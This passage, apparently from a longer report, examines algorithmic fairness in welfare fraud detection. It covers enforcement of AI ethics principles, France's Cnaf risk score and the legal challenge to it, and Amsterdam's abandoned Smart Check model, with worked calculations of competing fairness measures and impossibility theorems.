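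The 14 and 6 per cent figures cannot be read as a decline, because the first is a share of formal commitments and the second a share of everything in the inventory. AlgorithmWatch also acknowledged in 2019 that some organisations might have mechanisms they had not described in public. An organisation might follow its principles without an enforcement procedure, or have a procedure and never use it. The counts mainly show how rarely an outsider could have found out whether an organisation followed its principles.

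The OECD's catalogue listed 938 tools for applying AI principles in July 2025, including 24 trust marks, which are labels for AI systems that meet certain criteria. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) found that the tools cluster around transparency, fairness and robustness. The trust marks mostly cover testing a finished system and monitoring it in use, and cover design and data collection much less. Ana's trouble began with the data, so a trust mark could easily have missed it. The paper counted tools using the OECD's classifications and did not measure whether any of them changed a system.

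### An experiment with a code of ethics

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics changes people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, on topics such as collecting users' data, reporting a problem and being honest with a customer. They told only some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario, among students or professionals.

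An experiment this small can miss real effects. Suppose the professionals formed two equal groups and half of those without the code chose the better answer. The code would have had to raise that share by about 26 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Some participants may also have already known the code's main ideas.

The scenarios also left out most of what makes ethical choices hard at work, such as managers, deadlines and sales targets. This could bias the result in either direction. A code might matter less when money is at stake, or more because a developer could cite it against a manager. The experiment is fairly good evidence that handing people a code achieves little by itself, which agrees with the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, but it provides almost no evidence about codes that an employer enforces.

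### A company rewrites its principles

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. That October, Google declined to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. The principles therefore seem to have affected at least one decision, although Google was presumably still under pressure from the employees who had protested.

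In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, the executives who announced the change, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Whether or not they were right, Google had made the promise alone and could withdraw it without asking anyone who had relied on it.

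### The French score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) runs France's family benefits through 101 local offices. They pay child benefits, housing aid, a minimum income and a supplement for low-paid workers to 13.8 million households, according to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). In March 2010, the French data protection authority authorised a system for choosing which households to check.

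Cnaf was slow to let anyone examine its scoring algorithm. A speaker at a hearing of France's National Assembly described a 2012 Cnaf circular that recommended targeting people born outside the EU. Cnaf had replied that it no longer applied the circular and that a neutral algorithm now selected the files, but it refused to hand over the algorithm. When journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde investigated the score in 2023, Cnaf had no bias audit to show them.

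The new score estimates the risk of an overpayment of at least €600 that has lasted at least six months. It comes from a logistic regression, which multiplies the odds of such an overpayment by a fixed factor for each feature of a file. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that Cnaf built the model from 12,000 randomly selected files, of which 18 per cent contained such an overpayment. Random selection avoids the bias in Ana's model, which was trained only on past investigations.

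A household whose risk would otherwise be 18 per cent has odds of 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or 0.22. If it receives more than €250 a month of the supplement for low-paid workers, the model multiplies the odds by 2.7, and the risk rises to 37 per cent. If its benefits also total more than €1,400 a month, the model multiplies the odds by a further 1.9, and the risk reaches 53 per cent. An income of twice the minimum wage would instead have halved the original odds, lowering the risk to 10 per cent. These factors apply to the months before March 2025, when most of France began using income declarations that the state fills in from employers' data. A second model with 11 inputs covers the months since then and will replace the first completely in March 2027.

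Cnaf describes the design as ethical from the start. Before any statistical work began, it excluded nationality, gender, address, records of earlier checks, and records of how often people logged in or telephoned. It kept some other sensitive inputs if the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. Disability benefits met that condition but were later dropped because they did not improve the predictions. When La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case against Cnaf, announced its enlarged coalition in January 2026, it still listed disability benefits among the factors that raise a score, although this was no longer true of the new model.

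### What the committee found out

The ethics committee includes outside experts, claimants' associations, and members of Cnaf's board and staff. At its June meeting, recorded in Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), it ran out of time to discuss the ethics charter, and the director invited comments by email. Members did ask why the model looks only for overpayments, when claimants' mistakes can also cause underpayments.

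Cnaf answered at the October meeting that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90 per cent of underpayments but only 40 per cent of overpayments, according to the minutes, *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025). Checks therefore add more where claimants have received too much. This is a sensible reason to look for overpayments first, though it does not help households whose underpayments are among the other 10 per cent. Cnaf points out that checks can also end in the claimant's favour, as they did for a quarter of the money it corrected in 2024. It kept the target it had used since 2018.

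The committee learned most about single parents. The figures below come mainly from Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group on discrimination.

| Households | Share headed by a single parent |
|---|---|
| All claimants | About 16% |
| Those with a large, lasting overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model for months with pre-filled declarations | 40% |
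| Top 5% of scores, old model | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, old model | 49% |

The first row is a calculation. Large, lasting overpayments occur in 31 per cent of single parents' files and 18 per cent of all files. Single parents' share of these overpayments (27 per cent) should therefore be about 1.7 times their share of claimants.

Single parents do have more of these overpayments, but that explains only part of the pattern, because they account for about a quarter of the overpayments and nearly half of the very highest scores. A group tends to be overrepresented among the highest scores when its errors are easier to predict than another group's. Households whose errors are hard to predict then escape scrutiny, and a committee member suggested examining their treatment too. The last row matters most for what claimants experience, because investigators receive the files in order of score and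 check almost all of the top 1 per cent.

The new model gives single parents high scores through inputs other than single parenthood itself. Its input for the adults' employment puts 98 per cent of them in a broad category with a factor of exactly 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. But the model for the earlier months, for example, multiplies the odds by 1.9 if somebody in the household could be receiving child maintenance, whether or not they have declared any, and separated parents are more likely to be in that position.

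In October a member observed that the old and new models over-represented much the same groups. Cnaf agreed, explaining that the benefits had not changed fundamentally since 2018. The most important result in the French case is that the households at the top of the list still looked much the same after Cnaf had adopted a charter, consulted a committee and excluded sensitive inputs.

The committee's influence also had limits. In November the working group asked how a different target, such as overpayments of at least €1,000, would affect the results. Cnaf replied that this would require building a new model, which it considered disproportionate. The group also recommended that the work done on single parents be repeated for nationality and disability. Two months later Cnaf put the model into use.

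### The court case and Cnaf's defence

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn Cnaf's refusal to abandon the score (case no. 498440). Ten more have since joined in support, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026). They argue that the score discriminates and breaches data protection law.

In *Mémoire en réplique*, their lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, relied on a study that Cnaf's own statisticians had prepared for the ethics committee in October 2025. According to his later brief, *Mémoire en observations*, the study shows that single mothers, unemployed people and households that include someone from outside the EU are over-represented among the highest scores in both models. Nationality is not an input to the new model, so it must be associated with inputs that are.

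La Quadrature du Net goes too far in saying that Cnaf recognised the score's discriminatory effects in this study. Cnaf told the committee that "over-representation" was a statistical finding and not a value judgement, and the court has to decide whether it amounts to discrimination. La Quadrature du Net also says that the rights ombudsperson, the Défenseure des droits, "confirmed" the discrimination. Her opinion of 3 October 2025, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes it, is narrower. She concluded that Cnaf had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination, and had not given enough information to establish that checking some protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate.

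The difference depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under French law, once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must justify its conduct. Cnaf argued in court that this rule did not apply because the case has no identified victims. But in November, Cnaf's own ethics working group said that Cnaf had to demonstrate that its models do not discriminate.

In its defence, Cnaf says that investigators decide whom to check, and that 37 per cent of the files with scores of 0.9 or more went unchecked for a year. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replies that the share checked still rises with the score, from 28 per cent of files between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 per cent of those above 0.9. Some files may also have gone unchecked because of a rule rather than an investigator's judgement, since Cnaf leaves at least 12 months, and sometimes 18, between checks of this kind. He also quotes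 research that Cnaf commissioned from Vincent Dubois, which found that investigators tend to treat a file's selection as a presumption of fraud. In 2024, only 7 per cent of these checks ended in a finding of fraud.

Cnaf also stresses how little it uses the score. Its 166,000 score-based checks in 2024 were under 1 per cent of all checks, but more than nine-tenths of that total were automatic data exchanges with other public bodies. The score accounted for 46 per cent of on-site checks, which claimants have most reason to fear because an investigator can visit their home and question their neighbours.

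Cnaf's most persuasive defence is that most of the benefits at risk of error depend on household income, so almost any model that predicts overpayments will take account of poverty. Cnaf adds that selecting files at random, or by the largest payments, would put pressure on different people. This is true, but random selection would at least spread the pressure evenly. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh objects that needing facts such as income to calculate a benefit doesn't entitle Cnaf to use them to choose suspects. Cnaf could answer that investigators who pick their own files might also be biased, a possibility it raised with the committee.

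The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing that spring. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December. Cnaf has kept using the score in the meantime. In April it again described the model's ethical design in its *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), which reports on the €508.8 million of fraud it detected in 2025.

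### Ethics or outside pressure

The order of events makes it hard to credit Cnaf's ethics programme with everything that followed it.

| Date | Outside Cnaf | Inside Cnaf |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to March 2023 | The authority on access to public documents gives an opinion on a dispute over the code | Cnaf releases parts of old versions |
| December 2023 | Journalists publish their investigation | |
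| October 2024 | Fifteen organisations go to court | |
| March 2025 | | The ethics committee meets for the first time |
| October 2025 | The ombudsperson sends her opinion to the court | Cnaf gives the committee its study of over-represented groups |
| November and December 2025 | Ten more organisations join, and the claimants file the study | The working group discusses discrimination |
| January 2026 | The written phase of the case nears its end | Cnaf puts the new model into use and publishes its code |

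Cnaf would probably have replaced the old model anyway. It had built that model on data from 2015 to 2017, before several changes to the benefits, and the pre-filled declarations made it more outdated. Ethics may have influenced which inputs went into the replacement. Excluding records of logins and telephone calls looks like the clearest example, because Cnaf treats this as an ethical choice separate from its legal analysis of discrimination. Excluding nationality and gender is harder to attribute to ethics, since both are grounds of discrimination under French law and Cnaf was already defending a discrimination case.

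The publication of the code looks more like a response to pressure. Cnaf had refused for years to release the version in use, and it published the new code on 15 January 2026, about two weeks before the written phase was due to close. Five days later it was still defending the secrecy of the code in court, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh. Cnaf attributes the publication to its work with the ethics committee, and the working group had recommended wide publication of the model's documentation. But the group's discussion began with the high risk of litigation over such models in Europe. Two of the associations on the committee, Changer de Cap and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, are also suing Cnaf, so the committee's ethical advice is hard to separate from legal pressure.

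Some improvements owe more to benefits policy than to either. Claimants accept 96 per cent of the pre-filled declarations without asking for a change, and Cnaf expects the declarations to prevent many overpayments. The fall in single parents' share of the top scores, from 43 to 40 per cent, appears only in the model for months with pre-filled declarations. Cnaf also planned to lengthen the minimum gap between checks to 24 months, starting in March 2026. The previous June, committee members had asked about repeated checks, but Cnaf presents the longer gap as a benefit of the pre-filled declarations.

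The committee's most useful product may be the study of over-represented groups. No law seems to have required Cnaf to prepare it, and the claimants could hardly have produced it themselves. It supports Mökander and colleagues' argument that public commitments make an organisation easier to hold to account. But it mattered as much as it did because the claimants could take it to court. After they filed it, Cnaf argued that its own figures were not reliable or significant evidence. Another agency's lawyers might therefore advise against such a study unless the law required one.

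## Can fairness be settled by measurement?

Cnaf and the organisations suing it draw opposite conclusions from the same study of over-represented groups. A better study might not end the argument, because a score's fairness to two groups can be measured in several ways, and the same model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, tested it for bias more thoroughly than most public bodies would, and let journalists run their own tests. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives enough figures for readers to check the calculations.

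### Four measures of one model

Smart Check gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many applications were rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly left unflagged and wrongly left unflagged. For the first version of the model, the published percentages give roughly the following numbers per 1,000 applicants.

| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
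|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and an investigation was warranted | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but the application was in order | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, though an investigation was warranted | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and the application was in order | 393 | 226 |

Each fairness measure divides one of these numbers, or a sum of them, by another.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
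| Share flagged | Everyone flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone whose application was in order | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Statistical parity means flagging the same share of each group. The agency that investigated 6 per cent of single parents and 3 per cent of other claimants failed that test, but those two numbers cannot be used to assess it on the other three measures.

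Smart Check was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely to have done nothing wrong. A defender of the model could therefore correctly say that its flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants. A critic could also correctly reply that non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order had a 44 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants.

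Lighthouse Reports had data from three stages of the project and does not say which stage these percentages describe. They probably come from the files of past investigations that the city used to train and test the model, because about half of the applications in the matrix warranted investigation. That share fits those files but not ordinary applicants, of whom caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent. This evidence isn't conclusive, because non-Dutch applicants' false positive share is 29 per cent higher than Dutch applicants', close to the 30 per cent gap that Lighthouse Reports gives for a later trial run.

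### How base rates force a gap

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that connects these measures and includes two more quantities. The base rate, *p*, is here the share of a group's applications that warrant investigation. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of those applications that the model flags.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* applications warrant investigation, and the model catches TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) wrong ones. An FDR of one third, for instance, means one wrong flag for every two correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* applications that were in order gives the false positive rate:

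FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × TPR

The published figures are enough to calculate the right-hand side. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives 1 − *p*, because both have the number of wrong flags as their numerator. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 0.53, so the base rate is about 47 per cent. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 0.40, so the base rate is about 60 per cent. Subtracting the false positive share from the share flagged leaves the correct flags, which were 20.88 per cent of Dutch applicants and 35.36 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. Dividing these by the base rates shows that the model flagged about 44 per cent of the Dutch applications that warranted investigation and 59 per cent of the non-Dutch ones.

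| | *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) | FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.888 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.259 |
| Non-Dutch | 1.482 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.439 |

Suppose the city had equalised both the false discovery rate (FDR) and the true positive rate (TPR). Each of the two middle columns would have the same value for both groups, and the false positive rates would differ by the ratio of the numbers in the first column, which is 1.67. If the FDR were 36 per cent and the TPR 50 per cent in both groups, the model would wrongly flag 25 per cent of Dutch applicants whose applications were in order and 42 per cent of non-Dutch ones. Other shared values would change these percentages but not their ratio. The gap disappears only if the model wrongly flags nobody or correctly flags nobody.

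Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. In the data, which came from a Florida county, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ that much, a label that is equally reliable for both groups will unavoidably produce a gap like the one ProPublica found.

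She also showed that if every flag brings a fixed penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between two groups by that penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If every Smart Check flag had delayed a payment by four weeks, innocent Dutch applicants would have waited an extra 1.0 weeks on average, and innocent non-Dutch applicants an extra 1.8 weeks.

### The general theorem

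Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anybody sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group who score 0.6, for example, 60 per cent really have the feature that the score predicts.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who have the feature get the same average score in both groups.
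- **Balance for the negative class.** People who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

Mathematically, a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people without the feature and *y* the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

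(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which is perfect prediction. With Amsterdam's base rates and a *y* of 0.7, for example, *x* would have to be 0.27 for Dutch applicants and 0.44 for non-Dutch ones. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, and many pairs of values satisfy it.

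Statistical parity, which requires that groups be flagged at the same rate, adds a further conflict. A group's flagged share is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where *p* is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their flagged shares differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model flags deserving and undeserving cases equally often, which would make it useless. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines this conflict.

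None of these proofs depends on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to human decision-makers, so Amsterdam could not avoid it by going back to caseworkers.

### What the theorem still allows

Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem when it writes that reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias by another measure. The theorem rules out meeting all the criteria at once, but it is still possible to improve on several of them together. Smart Check's own figures show that this would have happened if the city had cancelled a random 35 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants.

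| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, original | Non-Dutch, after cancelling flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 28.6% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 11.5% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 38.6% |

The gap in the false discovery rate stays the same and every other gap shrinks. This would be a bad policy, because the model would miss more errors and the city would treat people differently by nationality. But it requires neither a better model nor new data, so the trade-off is less strict than "invariably" implies. A more accurate model could do better still. A model that made no mistakes would have no gap in either the false positive rate or the false discovery rate, and the shares it flagged would differ by 13 points instead of 18.

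Researchers have looked for ways to satisfy competing fairness criteria approximately. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for adjusting a model's outputs to bring it as close as possible to three criteria at once. In its experiments, fairness improved on all three with little loss of performance. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows that, if a small margin of error is allowed, many models have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and reliability of flags across groups, even when base rates differ moderately.

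How much this helps depends on the size of the base-rate gap and on what counts as small. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that a score's shortfalls in calibration and balance, suitably weighted, add up to at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. With a gap of 13 points and an average error of 0.4, the minimum total is about 5 points.

When few people in either group have errors, a small percentage-point gap in false positive rates can still matter. If two groups have base rates of 7 and 10 per cent, and the model has a false discovery rate of 60 per cent and a true positive rate of 40 per cent for both, their false positive rates are 4.5 and 6.7 per cent. A tolerance of three percentage points would pass this model as fair, although honest members of one group are 48 per cent more likely to get a letter. Bell and colleagues are right that the theorem is less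 of an obstacle than people often assume, but somebody still has to choose the tolerance and decide whether to express it in percentage points or as a ratio.

### The experiment in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check, an AI system, was supposed to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share ending in a rejected application. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

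The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

Amsterdam's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte were among those who approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. Its objections led the city to drop several inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

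The city decided to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by 1 − *p*, so when base rates differ, equal shares mean unequal rates. If the model wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each group in the matrix above, a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have a 26 per cent chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one 35 per cent. The two measures are nearly equal among ordinary applicants, because most of them have done nothing wrong. The city's choice of measure therefore mattered much more for the training data than it would have in daily use.

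In a trial run, the developers applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined them without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

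The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less, so that the model no longer learned a link between nationality and suspicion. For example, if investigators had marked 47 per cent of files in one group and 60 per cent in another of equal size as worth investigating, reweighting could bring both to the average of 53.5 per cent. Each marked file would get a weight of 1.14 in the first group and 0.89 in the second, and each unmarked file 0.88 and 1.16. When Amsterdam did this for Western and non-Western nationalities, their false positive shares became almost equal. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

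In the summer of 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly increased, and the model was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

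The public record is less clear about how the pilot ended. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still includes more equal treatment and better accuracy than staff among the model's advantages, without mentioning that neither appeared in the pilot.

### Why the model failed

The impossibility theorem explains only a small part of what happened. It accounts for the conflict between measures in the first model, and it means that the larger gap in the false discovery rate after reweighting was to be expected. But the city was trying to equalise only one measure, which is always possible on a given set of data. The theorem cannot explain why a model that met this target on old applications missed it on new ones, or why it flagged so many people.

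Bad labels may have done more damage. The model learned from investigators' opinions about which files deserved attention, and the city admitted that these opinions were subjective. The base rates of 47 and 60 per cent come from investigators' conclusions about people already chosen for investigation, so they may not reflect real differences between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

Such errors can reverse a fairness result. Suppose the true base rate among the non-Dutch applicants was also 47 per cent, and investigators had wrongly marked another 127 of every 1,000 files. If the model flagged those files as often as the other marked ones, about 75 of its apparently correct flags would have been wrong. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be 48 per cent instead of 33, and they would fare worse on every measure, including the only one that had favoured them.

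In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) explains that agencies can't reliably estimate false positive or false negative rates from past checks without further assumptions, because nobody knows the right answer for people who were never checked. Random checks like Cnaf's solve this, but some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed found them hard to justify to inspectors, who feel they are wasting time on people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong. COMPAS has a similar problem because its data record only who was caught reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes.

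Reweighting the data can't correct wrong labels, because it doesn't reveal which files investigators misjudged. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when they used data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the name.

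A simpler explanation for the excess of investigations is that more than half of the training files were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged about 7 per cent of real applicants. If 70 in every 1,000 new applications deserved investigation and the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants still applied, the model would catch 31 of the 70 and wrongly flag 240 of the other 930. It would flag nearly four times as many people as the caseworkers, and almost nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. The real error rates probably differed, but the model would clearly still flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess to too low a threshold, which the city could easily have raised.

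The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The developers had tuned the weights to one set of past cases, and the applicants of summer 2023 may have differed from those cases in ways that made the correction too large, though nobody has shown that this happened.

Chance may also have played a part. Suppose women submitted half of the 1,600 applications, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a relative gap of 22 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, so there might have been no real bias. If the rates were instead 30 and 36.6 per cent, the relative gap would be the same, but the interval would run from 2 to 11 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Comparing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one gap will appear by chance.

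Small samples also limit how finely anyone can check for discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants and to women but unfair to migrant women. Splitting 1,600 applications by gender, nationality and parenthood gives eight groups averaging 200 people. If the model wrongly flags a tenth of them, each group contains about 20 wrong flags, too few to detect anything but a very large difference between groups. De Koning concluded that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate. A longer pilot would have given a better answer but exposed more applicants to wrongful investigations.

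### What the measures leave out

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and four colleagues argue that computer scientists often misjudge fairness because they treat a model as separable from the people and institutions around it. They describe five "traps": examining only the model when the outcome depends on a larger system, reusing a tool in a setting it was not made for, assuming that a formula can capture everything fairness means, ignoring how a new tool changes the behaviour of people around it, and overlooking solutions that involve no technology.

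The measures above all concern Smart Check's flags, but a flag only started the review. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. If those employees were quicker to believe a flag on a migrant's file, equal flagging could still lead to unequal treatment. The city wrote instructions and trained staff not to trust the model too much, but a bias test on the model can't show whether this worked. Nor can it show whether an applicant could understand and contest a flag, which many people would consider part of being treated fairly.

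Weerts makes a compatible argument from discrimination law. Measuring fairness resembles the legal test for indirect discrimination, because both compare outcomes between groups. But an analyst has to choose which outcome counts as a disadvantage, which characteristic to examine, which groups to compare, and how large a gap to accept. These choices depend on context. American researchers often use the rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's. Weerts points out that this rule comes from guidance on US employment law and has no standing in the Netherlands.

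The choice of comparison can greatly change the result. In the COMPAS data, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white defendants who did not. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, gender, earlier offences and charge severity, the figure was 1.7. Which figure better measures unfairness depends partly on whether the criminal record is a fair basis for comparison, and it may not be if the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. Similarly, in Smart Check, comparing only applicants who have moved equally often might shrink the gap between Dutch people and migrants, but that would be a good defence only if moving house is a good reason to suspect someone.

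Technical corrections can also reach a target in ways nobody wanted. A developer can close a gap in error rates by making more mistakes about the group that was better off, which helps no one. None of the professionals Weerts interviewed used any of the hundreds of correction methods that computer scientists have published. Several were reluctant to use them and preferred to look for the cause of a difference. If members of a group make more errors because they don't know about an obligation, for example, an agency can explain it to them.

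### Who should choose

Data scientists can estimate a model's error rates, calculate how uncertain those estimates are and work out which combinations of error rates the model can achieve. But they have no special authority to decide how many innocent people a city should investigate to find one error, which groups it must protect or how large a gap between groups is tolerable. Amsterdam's 2022 *Fairness Handbook* describes developing an algorithm as "a series of human choices". In Weerts's interviews, several developers said that they should not be the ones to choose an acceptable gap, and that their organisations sometimes left too much of that choice to them.

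A report by a Dutch state commission finds that public bodies often present data-driven profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision on whether it is desirable. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, when officials had already chosen the fairness measure. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote. She thinks questions such as what counts as bias are political or ethical and can't go "into a checkbox".

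The council could have made that choice without learning any algebra. Officials might have presented two options, using the base rates in the matrix. Under the first, a flag is equally reliable for everybody, but the city investigates 25 per cent of innocent Dutch applicants and 42 per cent of innocent non-Dutch ones. Under the second, the city investigates 33 per cent of innocent applicants in both groups, but 42 per cent of flagged Dutch applicants turn out to be innocent, against 30 per cent of flagged non-Dutch ones. A third option would be to use no model. Members would probably disagree about which option was fairest, but that is the right question for them to debate, and voters could hold them responsible for the result.

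A vote alone would not protect claimants well. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, a small minority of its residents, and a council majority could easily accept a burden that falls on others. Discrimination law has to limit what the majority may choose. Recipients also need more influence than the Participation Council had, since the city could take its advice on inputs and ignore its advice to stop. A reasonable minimum would be to require the elected council to vote on any advice to stop before a pilot begins. Consultation after the main decisions may not reduce people's opposition. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which measures such as a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition to it.

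In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in her university's magazine, Cursor, Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty International that the government should perhaps stop using such systems, but as an engineer she thinks careful use should be possible in some cases. She also doubts that using them is efficient, given the cost of doing it properly, and suggests that preventing fraud might be a better use of the effort.

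Amsterdam still had a choice to make about fairness after it stopped Smart Check. It went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly picked women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

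## Who uncovered the failures of welfare systems, and what stopped them?

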